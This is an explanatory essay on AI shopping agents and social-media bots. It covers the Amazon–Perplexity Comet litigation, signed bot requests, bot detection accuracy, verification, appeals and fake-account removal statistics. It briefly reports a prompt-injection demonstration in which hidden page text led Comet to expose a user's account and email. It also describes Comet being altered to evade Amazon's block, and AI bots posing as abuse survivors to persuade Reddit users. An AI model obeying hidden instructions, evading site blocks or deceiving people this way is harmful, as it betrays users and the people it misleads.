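Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products would not have permission to operate in Amazon's shop, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a distinctive user-agent string, the line of text naming the browser that is sent with each request to a website. The string would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025. It alleges in its complaint, summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier. Amazon sued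 in November.

#### Identification

Amazon's conditions of use require agents to identify themselves. Its complaint, quoted in Educated Guesswork, accuses Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome, so that the agent "covertly poses as a human customer". Amazon argues that it needs to know when software is acting inside a private account, partly because criminals can hijack such software. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a model that reads the page may follow them as if they came from the user. The browser company Brave demonstrated this on Comet. When a user asked for a summary of a Reddit page, hidden text on the page led the agent to expose the user's Perplexity account and email.

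The best defence of Comet's user-agent string is that hardly any browser sends an accurate one. Chrome's string includes the names of Mozilla and Safari because websites used to serve worse pages to browsers they did not recognise. Vivaldi and Brave, which like Comet build on Chrome's open-source code, often send Chrome's string. Educated Guesswork concludes that the charge of false identification has little merit.

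That explains why a new browser would borrow Chrome's name, but it is a weaker explanation for why its requests don't show when the assistant, rather than the person, is acting. Perplexity could have kept Chrome's string for compatibility and added a separate marker. But Amazon wanted the marker in order to block the agent, so a truthful one would have ended the service on Amazon.

#### User choice

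Perplexity argues that shoppers may use whatever tool they like. It told the court that the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by Comet's users (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025), the company also said that users' login details stay on their own devices, and that Amazon was more interested in showing people advertisements than in making shopping easier.

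Amazon has money at stake. Sellers pay to appear high in its search results, and an agent told to find the cheapest suitable kettle can ignore those paid placements. Amazon treats this as a loss to customers, who miss the shopping experience it has spent decades refining. But people choose to install Comet, and someone who sends an agent to Amazon has presumably decided to do without that experience. Amazon's security argument is much stronger, although it would apply equally to a browser with an ordinary software flaw, and Amazon does not demand the right to approve browsers.

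After Meta launched an assistant called Muse, an Amazon spokesperson said that apps offering to buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The comparison fits an assistant that sells a shopping service under its own brand, but it fits less well if the assistant is a kind of browser, because restaurants don't choose which phone a customer orders from.

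#### What the courts decided

On 9 March 2026 the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending a full decision) on the ground that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access and that permission from Amazon's customers made no difference, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeal court put the order on hold eight days later, before it took effect.

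On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the injunction. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law that punishes unauthorised access to computers, and on a similar Californian statute. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges considered the assistant a tool and not a person, so in the legal sense it is the user who "accesses" Amazon, from the user's own computer. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an agent.

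The court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" on the evidence before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. EFF, which had filed a brief making the same point about who operates the tool, called the ruling legally and technically correct.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. In its filing, it warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents" entering secure systems on terms the owners could not set (MLex, 2026). On 10 September the court turned Amazon down again and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

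The lawsuit continued in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. According to Constantin, the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The appeal court based its ruling on the evidence it had, so a different account of what those servers do could reopen the question of who accessed Amazon.

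That question has no clear technical answer. Amazon's lawyer argued to the appeal judges that the user was not acting alone, because the shopping would stop if someone cut the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer. Educated Guesswork replies that Perplexity runs the model on its own servers for commercial reasons and could put a weaker one on the user's computer, where it would keep working without any connection to Perplexity. Amazon would probably object to that just as much. A company could also do the opposite and send its own commands through a customer's browser without the customer knowing. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to draw a line between companies that make tools and companies that act through their customers, but says nobody yet knows where.

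The lawyer's observation about the connection also matters for stopping agents, whether or not it succeeds as a legal argument. The court placed responsibility for access with millions of separate users, but Perplexity can switch off the assistant for all of them. Amazon can act against users under its terms, but it would have to punish its own paying customers one at a time.

Amazon can still block the software itself when it recognises it. It blocked Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Users saw a pop-up message about an "unauthorized AI agent". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and uses them without seeing them. Both descriptions could be accurate. Keeping a password from the model is a sensible precaution, but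 an agent that is already logged in can place orders without the password.

### Signed requests

A user-agent string is poor evidence of a bot's identity because any program can send any text. Web Bot Auth replaces this unverified name with a digital signature. Engineers at Cloudflare and other companies are developing it through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

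A company that runs agents creates a pair of mathematically linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own web domain. When one of its agents requests a page, the agent's software assembles a short text containing the domain of the site being visited, the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key, the tag "web-bot-auth" and usually the public key's address. The software signs this text with the private key and attaches the signature to the request.

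The site fetches the public key, rebuilds the same text from the request it received and runs a calculation that succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. It also checks that the signature has not expired and that the signed domain is its own. An impostor without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, and someone who intercepts a signature meant for a bookshop cannot use it at a bank because the domains differ.

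A site can therefore use a valid signature to identify the company whose key signed the request. For ChatGPT Agent, for example, which signs its requests this way, that company is OpenAI. The site can't tell from the signature which OpenAI customer gave the instructions, so a swindler's requests carry the same credentials as an honest shopper's. In its basic form, the signature also doesn't cover the contents of an order or a post.

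Signing requests offers no protection against hijacking. If hidden text on a page causes an agent to send its owner's email to a stranger, the agent's software will still sign the requests correctly. A dishonest operator can also sign. The kettle shop could buy a domain for a few dollars, publish a key there and sign every request from all 40 accounts. But the platform could then block the domain and catch every account behind it, so the shop would do better not to sign at all. An unsigned request could come from a person, an old script or an agent in disguise.

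Signatures work best when agents get something in return for signing, such as fewer puzzles to solve or a higher rate limit. A site that uses signatures only to block agents gives other agents a reason to imitate Chrome instead. Perplexity had that reason in 2025, and signing would not have removed it. A signature would have given Amazon better proof that the visitor was Perplexity's Comet browser, but the two companies would still have disagreed about whether Amazon could block it.

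### Whether strict rules drive bots underground

Critics of tight API rules also argue that when the official API is expensive or closed, people who want automation use the website without telling anyone. Amazon, for example, offers an API to affiliates, who earn commission by sending it customers, but Educated Guesswork notes that the terms prohibit apps that imitate Amazon's own shopping features. Anyone who wants a different way to shop there has no approved channel. Browser agents get around this by using the public website as if it were an API.

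There is also a market for undeclared access. Google and Reddit are suing SerpApi, which collects search results for paying customers. They allege that it helps those customers avoid blocks with false user-agent strings, changing network addresses, and proxies that make the traffic look like ordinary browsing. People will evidently pay to get around restrictions, but cheaper registration might not have led them to register, since some wanted data that the sites would not have sold them at any price.

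A fee is certain to deter only people who meant to follow the rules. Twitter, now X, ended most free use of its API in 2023 and introduced paid plans starting at $100 a month. New York's transit authority stopped posting service alerts there that April, after its access had failed twice and it faced a charge of about $50,000 a month. Within a week, Twitter exempted public services that post transport, weather and emergency information. A seller of fake followers did not face these charges because it had never asked for permission. At the prices in the Cambridge study, $100 would pay for the phone verification of about 1,000 new X accounts.

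Platforms still have reason to charge for automated posting or review it first. A fee or a review makes it harder for a spammer who has lost one key to register for another, and a registered bot is far easier to stop than an undeclared one. Wikipedia's approval process is strict, but its API is free, and bot operators only have to wait for approval. That may not suit a commercial platform with thousands of applicants and no volunteers to read their code, but X takes a similar approach by requiring written approval for AI reply bots, whose mistakes would bother the most people.

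Researchers have the strongest complaint because they mostly want to read posts rather than publish them, so charging them does nothing to stop spam. It also reduces the number of outsiders who can check how many bots a platform has, since work such as Ng and Carley's study of 200 million Twitter users needs bulk data. More than 100 studies of X were cancelled, suspended or changed, according to a 2023 survey of 167 researchers by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, reported by Reuters.

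X's rules don't let a researcher who can't afford the API collect public posts through the website instead. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, partly because the price and the ban obstructed researchers' access to public data. Platforms could avoid much of this problem by giving researchers read-only API keys with generous rate limits, and they could revoke these keys like any others.

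## Detecting undisclosed automation and correcting mistakes

An operator who intends to break a platform's rules will not register a bot, label it or sign its requests. The platform then has to infer automation from what it can observe, and every method of doing so also flags some real people.

### The signals

Platforms say little about how they detect bots, because bot operators would use the information to avoid detection. Reddit accidentally revealed some of its methods in 2021. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) describes how a fault let a volunteer moderator see, for about an hour, Reddit's internal notes on comments that its spam filter had removed. The note on one comment, from an account less than two hours old, listed a spam score of 0.73, four reports from other users, a Gmail address, the user's internet provider, and technical details of the browser and its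 encrypted connection.

Some of this evidence exists before an account posts anything. The platform knows the email domain, whether the phone number belongs to a cheap virtual range, and how many other accounts have registered from the same network address. Reddit checks such signals at sign-up, according to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026). Operators can get past these checks by paying for better phone numbers and connections.

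The timing of posts can reveal automation, but it is easy to fake. A crude script posts every ten minutes all night, or answers a question four seconds after it appears. Its operator can fix this in an afternoon by adding random pauses and a few hours of inactivity each night. Checking timing therefore catches mostly careless operators and those who need a high volume of activity, such as sellers of fake followers, who can't slow down much without losing business.

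Platforms can use device and network traits to detect programs that send requests without a real browser. Such a program's user-agent string may identify it as Chrome, even though it lists its encryption methods in an order that Chrome never uses. Its requests may also come from a data centre, while its profile describes a retired teacher in Ohio. Neither trait reveals an agent that uses a browser on its owner's laptop, which is partly why banks have had trouble telling agents from customers.

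Links between accounts are harder to hide, because the accounts in a campaign have to act together. The kettle shop's 40 accounts may share a server address, follow one another or stop posting at the same moment when the program crashes. A language model can word each testimonial differently, but all 40 still have to praise the same kettle. Reddit now uses language models to look for coordination that its older systems missed. Real people coordinate too, so these checks risk flagging them by mistake. Union members, for example, may all post the same message on the same morning because the union asked them to.

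### Why text is a weaker clue than it was

Older detectors relied heavily on wording, since scripted bots repeated themselves and filled their posts with links and hashtags. Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, warned that operators could use language models to make bots harder to detect. Better tools removed the awkward phrasing that operators' cheap tools had produced.

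Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, compared bot detectors on 2,432 Twitter accounts that people had labelled as human or bot. One detector used only the text of a profile and a single post. Another used only the account's history and profile details, such as its age, follower counts and the digits in its name. Katyal scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen bot as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The text detector scored 0.83 and the history detector 0.98. A third detector, which used both kinds of information, did barely better than the history detector.

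Katyal then edited the bots' posts so that they had about as many links, hashtags and mentions as human posts, and reduced the capitals and exclamation marks. The text detector's score on a held-out test set fell from 0.84 to 0.79. When Katyal changed the text measurements directly to resemble those of humans, the score fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Using a real language model would probably give a score between these two. The history detector was unaffected because rewriting a post does not change the age of the account.

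The humans in the data were also easy for the history detector to tell from bots. About 46% of them had verified badges, against 1% of the bots, and the average human (on the logarithmic scale that Katyal used) had nearly 10,000 followers. New users with few followers are much harder to tell from bots than established accounts like these. Operators can also buy old accounts, steal real ones or leave new ones to age for a year, and Katyal acknowledges that account age does not expose such accounts.

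If a platform used even a perfect test for machine-written text to find bots, it would wrongly flag people who post text a model wrote and miss bots that copy human writing.

### High scores on old data

Published accuracy figures remain very high, with *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, citing detection work with accuracy above 98%. But *TRACE-Bot* (2026), which proposes a new detector, reports that bots driven by language models have notably reduced the performance of leading detectors. Both can be true because the high scores come from benchmarks, which are collections of accounts already labeled as bots or humans.

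*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots and 225 recruited participants, of whom 86 were active. The software controlling the bots had learned by trial and error, earning points for gaining human followers and shifting opinions, and losing points when a detector suspended one of its accounts. BotBuster, a detector that was 97% accurate on a 2017 benchmark, was only 52% accurate on this network. Another detector labelled every account a bot and was right 51% of the time. BotBuster did about as well as chance even though the bots had trained against a different detector.

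When the researchers pooled the participants' reports and gave more weight to the better judges, 67% of the flagged accounts were bots, a higher share than the ready-made detectors achieved. But nobody reported 228 of the 305 accounts, and 38 of those were bots. People and software tended to flag different accounts, so combining them helped. The most precise combination correctly identified bots in 87% of the accounts it flagged, but missed about a third of the bots. That combination used detectors retrained on labelled accounts from the same experiment, and a platform would not have such labels on the first day of a new campaign.

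Training data is a large part of the problem. *FATe of Bots* (Ng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 51 papers that introduced detectors between 2015 and 2024. About 94% of the detectors were trained on X data and 84% on mainly English posts. The paper also tested a multilingual version of BotBuster on nine existing datasets, where it misclassified 1.3% of users who wrote mainly in English and 3.1% of the others. Detectors trained on American accounts may also mistake normal behaviour for automation in places where families share a phone or people use social media mainly to sell things.

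The data is also old. *FISSION* (2026), a paper from September, still uses a Twitter collection from 2015 in which the bots and the humans largely came from different sources. A detector can score well on such a collection by learning to tell the sources apart, which doesn't help on a live platform. *FISSION* acknowledges the problem and treats its result only as a comparison within that dataset. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, recommends that researchers first try very simple models on their training data. If a rule as crude as "fewer than 30 followers" separates the two groups, the data is too easy. X's charges for API access have made newer data expensive to collect.

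### When most accounts are human

Suppose a platform runs a detector on one million accounts, and it catches 90% of bots and wrongly flags 2% of humans, which would be a good result on live accounts. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are bots, depends heavily on how many of the million accounts are bots.

| | If 5% are bots | If 1% are bots |
|---|---|---|
| Bots on the platform | 50,000 | 10,000 |
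| Bots flagged | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| Humans on the platform | 950,000 | 990,000 |
| Humans flagged | 19,000 | 19,800 |
| Precision | 70% | 31% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns. As bots become rarer, it has fewer to catch, while the number of humans it can wrongly flag hardly changes. If *p* is the share of accounts that are bots, *c* the share of bots caught and *f* the share of humans wrongly flagged, precision is *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

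Five per cent is a realistic share of bots for a large network. Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts, not all of them automated, made up about that share of Facebook's daily users in late 2025. Benchmark datasets usually contain a far higher share of bots. Katyal's history detector had a precision of 93% on a dataset in which 43% of the accounts were bots. With the same error rates on a platform where 5% are bots, its precision would be about 48%.

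A platform that automatically banned every account in the first column would remove 19,000 people along with 45,000 bots. Doing the same with the second column would ban more than two people for every bot. Wrongly banning a person also does more harm than missing a bot, because an operator who loses an X account can verify another for about ten cents, while a person may lose years of messages, customers or photographs.

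If 5% of accounts were bots, the platform could wrongly flag at most about one human in 2,100 if it wanted to catch 90% of bots and have 99% of its bans be correct. If 1% were bots, the limit would be about one in 10,900. The platform can get closer to these rates by acting only on the highest scores, though it will then miss more bots, and by requiring separate kinds of evidence for a ban. An automatic ban is reasonable for an account that is ten minutes old and has posted the same fraudulent link 400 times, because it is very unlikely to belong to an innocent person, but an odd posting schedule and a stiff writing style are not enough to justify a ban.

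False flags become a bigger problem when the detector runs every month. If its mistakes were independent from month to month, about 21% of humans would be falsely flagged at least once in a year. In practice, it would flag the same people repeatedly, perhaps because they use a screen reader or a privacy tool, and a platform that treats each flag as independent evidence would eventually ban them.

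### Bots that went unnoticed

In 2024, Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested the defences of eight platforms (*Social Media Bot Policies*). They created the accounts by hand, then used a program that controlled an ordinary browser to log in and post material generated with OpenAI's models. The program eventually posted on all eight platforms.

The researchers reported no suspensions on X, Reddit, Mastodon or LinkedIn, and no check that stopped the bot after sign-up. TikTok kept presenting CAPTCHAs until the researchers spaced their logins an hour or two apart. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts as fake before a fourth got through. Because a Threads account depends on an Instagram account, the first three attempts failed there too. On the fourth, the researchers had to verify a phone number, and the bot then ran without further interruption.

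The researchers suspected that Meta's systems had reacted to frequent logins, and possibly to profiles without pictures. The text can't have been the reason, because the posts said little more than "test". Such minimal posts also made the experiment mild, as did the fact that the bots replied to nobody and did not work together. The Reddit bot posted in a private forum where it broke no rule. A platform might reasonably ignore such an account even if it noticed it.

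The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit was much closer to a real influence campaign. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, reports that it ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The bots posted in r/changemyview, a forum with 3.8 million users where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posted more than 1,700 comments. Some of them posed as a survivor of statutory rape, a worker at a domestic violence shelter and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second model read some users' posting histories and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics so the bots could tailor their arguments.

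The research team said it had created 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, though other reports put the number in the dozens. With 13 accounts, 1,700 comments over four months is roughly one comment per account per day, and many people post more than that. The researchers also read the comments before posting them, which would have removed the most obvious mistakes.

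The experiment came to light because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it, which the researchers called a disclosure step (Ho, 2025). The moderators told their users in late April 2025. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, wrote that the company had not known about the experiment until it was over. Reddit may have removed some of the accounts as ordinary spam without realising they were part of an experiment.

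Lee announced that Reddit had banned all the accounts, would send the university and the researchers "formal legal demands", and would improve its detection of inauthentic content. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* adds that the university's ethics committee had given the team non-binding advice to comply fully with the platform's rules. The university opened an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

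A platform that detects bots can still be overwhelmed by them. Digg, a site where users' votes decide which links appear prominently, opened its relaunched version to the public in January 2026 and closed it two months later. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts using its own tools and those of outside vendors, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Digg*. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said the company could no longer trust the votes and comments on the site. He also admitted, as Reuters reported on 13 March, that Digg had failed to establish itself against larger rivals, so bots were not the only reason for the closure.

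The strongest signals in Katyal's data were an account's age and number of followers. Unlike Facebook and Reddit, Digg had been open for only eight weeks, so none of its accounts were old or had many followers. Voting made the problem worse, because a vote has no text to examine and a few dozen early votes may be enough to move a link up the page.

### Asking for proof of a person

When a detector is right only 70% of the time, a platform can ask flagged accounts to prove that a person is present. Reddit announced such checks along with its bot labels and had begun using them by July 2026. It asks for verification when an account shows signs of automation, such as how fast it posts. Reddit expects most users never to see a request. An account that fails may be restricted, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

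The second step can improve precision a great deal. Suppose that 80% of flagged bots fail the check, and that 5% of flagged people also fail because they lose patience or have an old phone. Of the 64,000 flagged accounts in the 5% example, 36,000 bots and 950 people would then fail, so about 97% of the failures would be bots. If only 1% of accounts were bots, the figure would be 88%. These failure rates are invented, and fewer bots would fail as operators learned to beat the check. Even so, following a weak first test with a different second one is clearly better than banning accounts on the first score.

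Verification methods differ in what they prove. Reddit's first choice is the passkey, a secret key stored on a phone or computer that the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The device uses the key to sign a challenge from the site, and the fingerprint never leaves the device. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes a Reddit post that describes the result as evidence that "a human probably did something". It does not show which human, or whether the same person has already verified other accounts, so the kettle shop's owner could verify all 40 accounts in ten minutes by touching a fingerprint reader once for each.

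To stop that, a platform needs evidence that each account belongs to a different person, which is more intrusive to collect. Services such as World ID use a biometric scan to establish that someone is a unique human. Government identity documents can do the same, though Reddit calls them the least secure and least private option and uses them where countries such as the UK and Australia require it. Reddit prefers outside services that do not tell it a user's real name or learn the user's Reddit name. If the two names are kept separate, a leak at one company does not connect a person to what they wrote. But users have to trust that this is the case, and someone who posts anonymously about an abusive employer may leave instead.

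Even a perfect identity check applies only to the moment it takes place. An account holder can pass it and, five minutes later, let an agent use the logged-in browser. The phone check on Threads had this limit in 2024. More frequent checks would make it harder to run 40 accounts, because somebody would have to keep answering them, though an operator could pay people to do so. The checks would annoy every real user whom the detector keeps flagging. They also wouldn't stop a shop owner with a single account from verifying it whenever Reddit asks and leaving all the writing to an agent.

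That may be good enough for some purposes. A platform that wants to stop one person from pretending to be 40 customers needs to limit accounts per person, and it can do that without knowing who or what wrote each post. Verification is much less useful to a forum like r/changemyview, whose users wanted to know whether they were arguing with a person.

### When the platform is wrong

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives one of the few public figures for mistakes. At the end of the first half of 2026, Meta's enforcement precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which means that about nine in every hundred enforcement actions on Facebook were wrong by Meta's own assessment. These figures cover most kinds of rule-breaking content, from nudity to threats, not just fake accounts. Multiplying the error rate by the number of fake accounts removed therefore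 would not show how many people Meta has wrongly banned.

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company obtains the figure by sampling content it has acted on and having people judge again whether each item broke the rules. Sometimes two people review an item, and a third settles any disagreement. The method is sensible, but reviewers apply Meta's rules as Meta understands them, so correctly applying an unreasonable rule counts as a success.

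Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also gives a more flattering figure, citing an earlier finding that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The error rate among removals could still be much higher, because almost all content stays up and so counts as correctly handled. Users who lose their accounts will care more about the error rate of nine in a hundred. People produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter on the two services, and 0.1% of even 100 billion is 100 million.

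Ng and colleagues studied what happens to people whom platforms mistake for bots by searching three Reddit forums in May 2024 for threads containing the phrase "I'm a bot". Of the 60 threads they read, 41 described such a mistake. Seventeen of the posters had lost access to their accounts or could not log in, and others could not post or send messages. One asked, "How am I supposed to prove I'm real if I can't do anything?" Only nine mentioned an appeal. Five of those said they had no way to make one, and four had received no reply, including one who had waited seven months for Facebook to respond.

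Those numbers don't measure how often appeals fail. People whose accounts came back within a day had little reason to start a thread about it, and some of the posters may really have been running bots. But the complaint about proof is fair, because a platform that suspends an account often suspends the user's means of reaching the platform as well. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* says that the board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, has agreed to examine for the first time how Meta disables accounts.

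Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account for breaking its rules must tell the user what it did and why, whether it used automated means, and how to contest the decision. Article 20 requires all but small platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision, and bars them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets a user who is still unhappy go to an independent dispute body, though the platform does not have to accept its ruling. California's abandoned 72-hour rule did not provide for such appeals.

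These duties make it hard for a platform to defend a shadowban, in which it hides an account's posts without telling the owner. One of the notes lyra saw recorded a shadowban on an account whose owner had pleaded with other users, in the hidden comment, to believe that they were not the same person as someone else. The owner would have seen the comment posted as normal and assumed that people were ignoring it.

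Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain their restrictions to the users affected, but it makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content. The Act's preamble mentions bots and fake accounts as typical sources of such content. The exception makes sense because an explanation would help a spammer avoid detection next time. But a platform that mistakes a person for a spam bot will also wrongly believe that the exception applies to her. She could complain under Article 20 if she found out that the platform had acted.

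### Label, slow down, challenge, suspend

A platform can base its response to a suspicious account on the strength of its evidence, and it has options between ignoring the account and deleting it.

| Response | Effect on a bot | Effect on a person flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Label the account as automated | It keeps posting, but readers know | Readers dismiss what the person writes |
| Slow it down | It loses volume | Little, unless the person posts a lot |
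| Challenge it | It stops, unless its operator answers | A minute's work, or a lockout for those who can't pass |
| Suspend it | It stops on that account | Loss of the account until an appeal succeeds |

A label is the mildest of the four responses for a bot whose operator has declared it. It is a poor response to mere suspicion, because a mistaken label publicly identifies a person as a machine, and that person has no easy way to show otherwise. Reddit's "App" label makes most sense for accounts whose automation is permitted and undisputed.

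Limiting how often an account can post does much less harm when the platform is wrong about the account. Cutting each of the kettle shop's 40 accounts from 50 posts a day to two would reduce the campaign from 2,000 posts a day to 80. The limit would not affect someone who posts once a day, but it also would not affect the Zurich bots, whose influence came from a small number of carefully aimed comments. Slowing accounts down works against spam and fake engagement, and it gives the platform time to look for links between accounts before taking stronger action.

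The challenge comes next because, although it inconveniences users, it produces new evidence. Platforms should offer more than one way to pass, so that a person without a recent phone can still get through, and should look more closely at an account that fails when the other evidence is thin. To suspend an account, a platform needs either strong evidence about that account or good evidence that it belongs to a group. If the platform can show that 40 accounts run from one server and praise the same kettle, it does not need to be sure that any single testimonial came from a program.

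Meta also lets people who commit a first, minor violation take a short course to have the penalty removed. Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* records that more than 7.1 million Facebook users became eligible in three months, and that 80% of those who started the course finished it. The course suits someone who misunderstood a spam rule, but it is the wrong remedy for someone who never broke one. An agent could probably pass it too. A person mistaken for a bot needs a human reviewer, and needs the platform to keep the account's posts, messages and followers until the appeal period ends.

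## Removing accounts and measuring whether it works

The benefit of suspending a fake account depends on what the account has already done and how soon its operator replaces it. Platforms publish little about either and mostly report how many accounts they removed.

### Meta's billions

Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it had acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. The figure was 1.4 billion a year earlier and 687 million in the second quarter of 2025. Yearly totals also vary widely. PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds* (2026) lists 6.5 billion for 2019, 2.6 billion for 2023 and 3.5 billion for 2025, based on Meta data compiled by VAB, a trade body for video advertising.

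Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of active accounts that are fake. The table combines figures from Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), which the company filed under a European code of conduct on disinformation, with those it filed for the first half of 2025.

| Quarter of 2025 | Fake accounts Meta acted against | Estimated prevalence on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 billion | 3% of monthly users |
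| Second | 687 million | 4% of monthly users |
| Third | 692 million | 4% of daily users |
| Fourth | 1.1 billion | 5% of daily users |

Removals fell by about a third between the first and second quarters, and prevalence rose. Removals then rose by more than half between the third and fourth quarters, and prevalence rose again. The prevalence percentages are rounded, so the real changes may be small. Meta also switched from monthly to daily users halfway through the year, so the 3% and the 5% are not comparable. For the first half of 2026, Meta reported steady prevalence across most kinds of violation and named nudity and graphic violence as exceptions.

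A platform's removal count rises when the platform gets better at finding fake accounts, but also when attackers create more of them. Meta expects its own count to vary as attackers create more or fewer fake accounts. The count excludes the millions of sign-ups that Meta blocks each day. If Meta learned to block an account at sign-up that it now removes five minutes later, its defences would improve and its count would fall. The count also includes some harmless accounts, such as a personal profile made for a pet.

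The count of removals is even more misleading when operators replace the accounts they lose. Suppose the kettle shop keeps 40 accounts running and replaces each one as soon as the platform removes it. If an account lasts ten days on average, the platform removes four a day, or 360 in 90 days. If the platform instead removes each account after one day, it removes 3,600 in the same period. The count is ten times higher, but 40 fake customers are still active on any given day. As long as the operator keeps the number of accounts steady, daily removals equal that number divided by the accounts' average lifetime.

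The same arithmetic can be applied to Facebook. Meta's 1.1 billion removals in a quarter come to about 12 million a day. If Facebook has around two billion daily users, a prevalence of 5% means about 100 million fake accounts. Dividing that by the daily removals gives an average lifetime of about eight days. But Meta catches many accounts within minutes. If nine in ten disappeared within an hour, the rest would have to last about 12 weeks on average to keep 100 million running. This estimate is crude because some fake accounts are never caught and so aren't counted in the removals. Still, it suggests that hardly anyone encountered most of the removed accounts, and that a much smaller group survives for months.

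Reddit says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day. That is less than a hundredth of Facebook's number, but the companies differ in size, what they count and how many attacks they face, so nobody can tell from the gap which is better at removing automated accounts.

Meta also reports a proactive rate of 99.9%, the share of accounts it acted against that its systems found before any user reported them. The rate covers only accounts that Meta acted against, so it doesn't measure how many it missed. If a platform had 1,000 fake accounts, and its software caught 400 while user reports led to the removal of one more, its proactive rate would be 99.8% with 599 fake accounts still running. If the platform ignored every user report, the rate would rise to 100%.

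### Buying bots to see which survive

An outsider who doesn't know which accounts on a platform are fake can test the platform by buying some that are. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga that is affiliated with NATO but doesn't speak for it, has tested platforms this way since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the sixth round, which ran from September to November 2025.

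The researchers registered 28 accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts from them. They paid ten commercial sellers to promote the posts. The sellers delivered about 99,000 likes, comments, shares and views, which the researchers traced to 30,011 accounts. The researchers checked how much of the engagement was still online after four weeks and how many of those accounts still existed after five. They give the same total price, €252, for this purchase and for a separate test of advertisements, so it is unclear what the engagement cost.

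The 2024 column below comes from the previous round, reported in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk, 2024). That round covered six platforms and included a four-week check.

| Platform | Accounts removed, 2024 | Accounts removed, 2025 | Fake engagement still online, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 2% | 96% | 70% |
| X | 50% | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 2% | 55% | 56% |
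| Bluesky | Not tested | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 25% | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 10% | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 3% | 4% | 68% or 83% |

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report an average removal rate of 50.4%, up from 13% in 2024. The 50.4% is the average of the seven platforms' rates, so the share removed out of all 30,011 accounts could be higher or lower. The 13% appears to be an error. The 2024 publication gave 15%, and dividing the sum of its six platforms' rates by seven instead of six gives 13%.

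VKontakte, a Russian social network, accounts for much of the improvement. Without it and the newcomer Bluesky, the average still rose from 18% to 40%, but the researchers may have made detection easier by buying about four times as much engagement as in 2024. After the earlier round, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk had suggested that their purchases escaped notice because they were so small. Platforms also had an extra week to catch the 2025 accounts, some of which came from different sellers.

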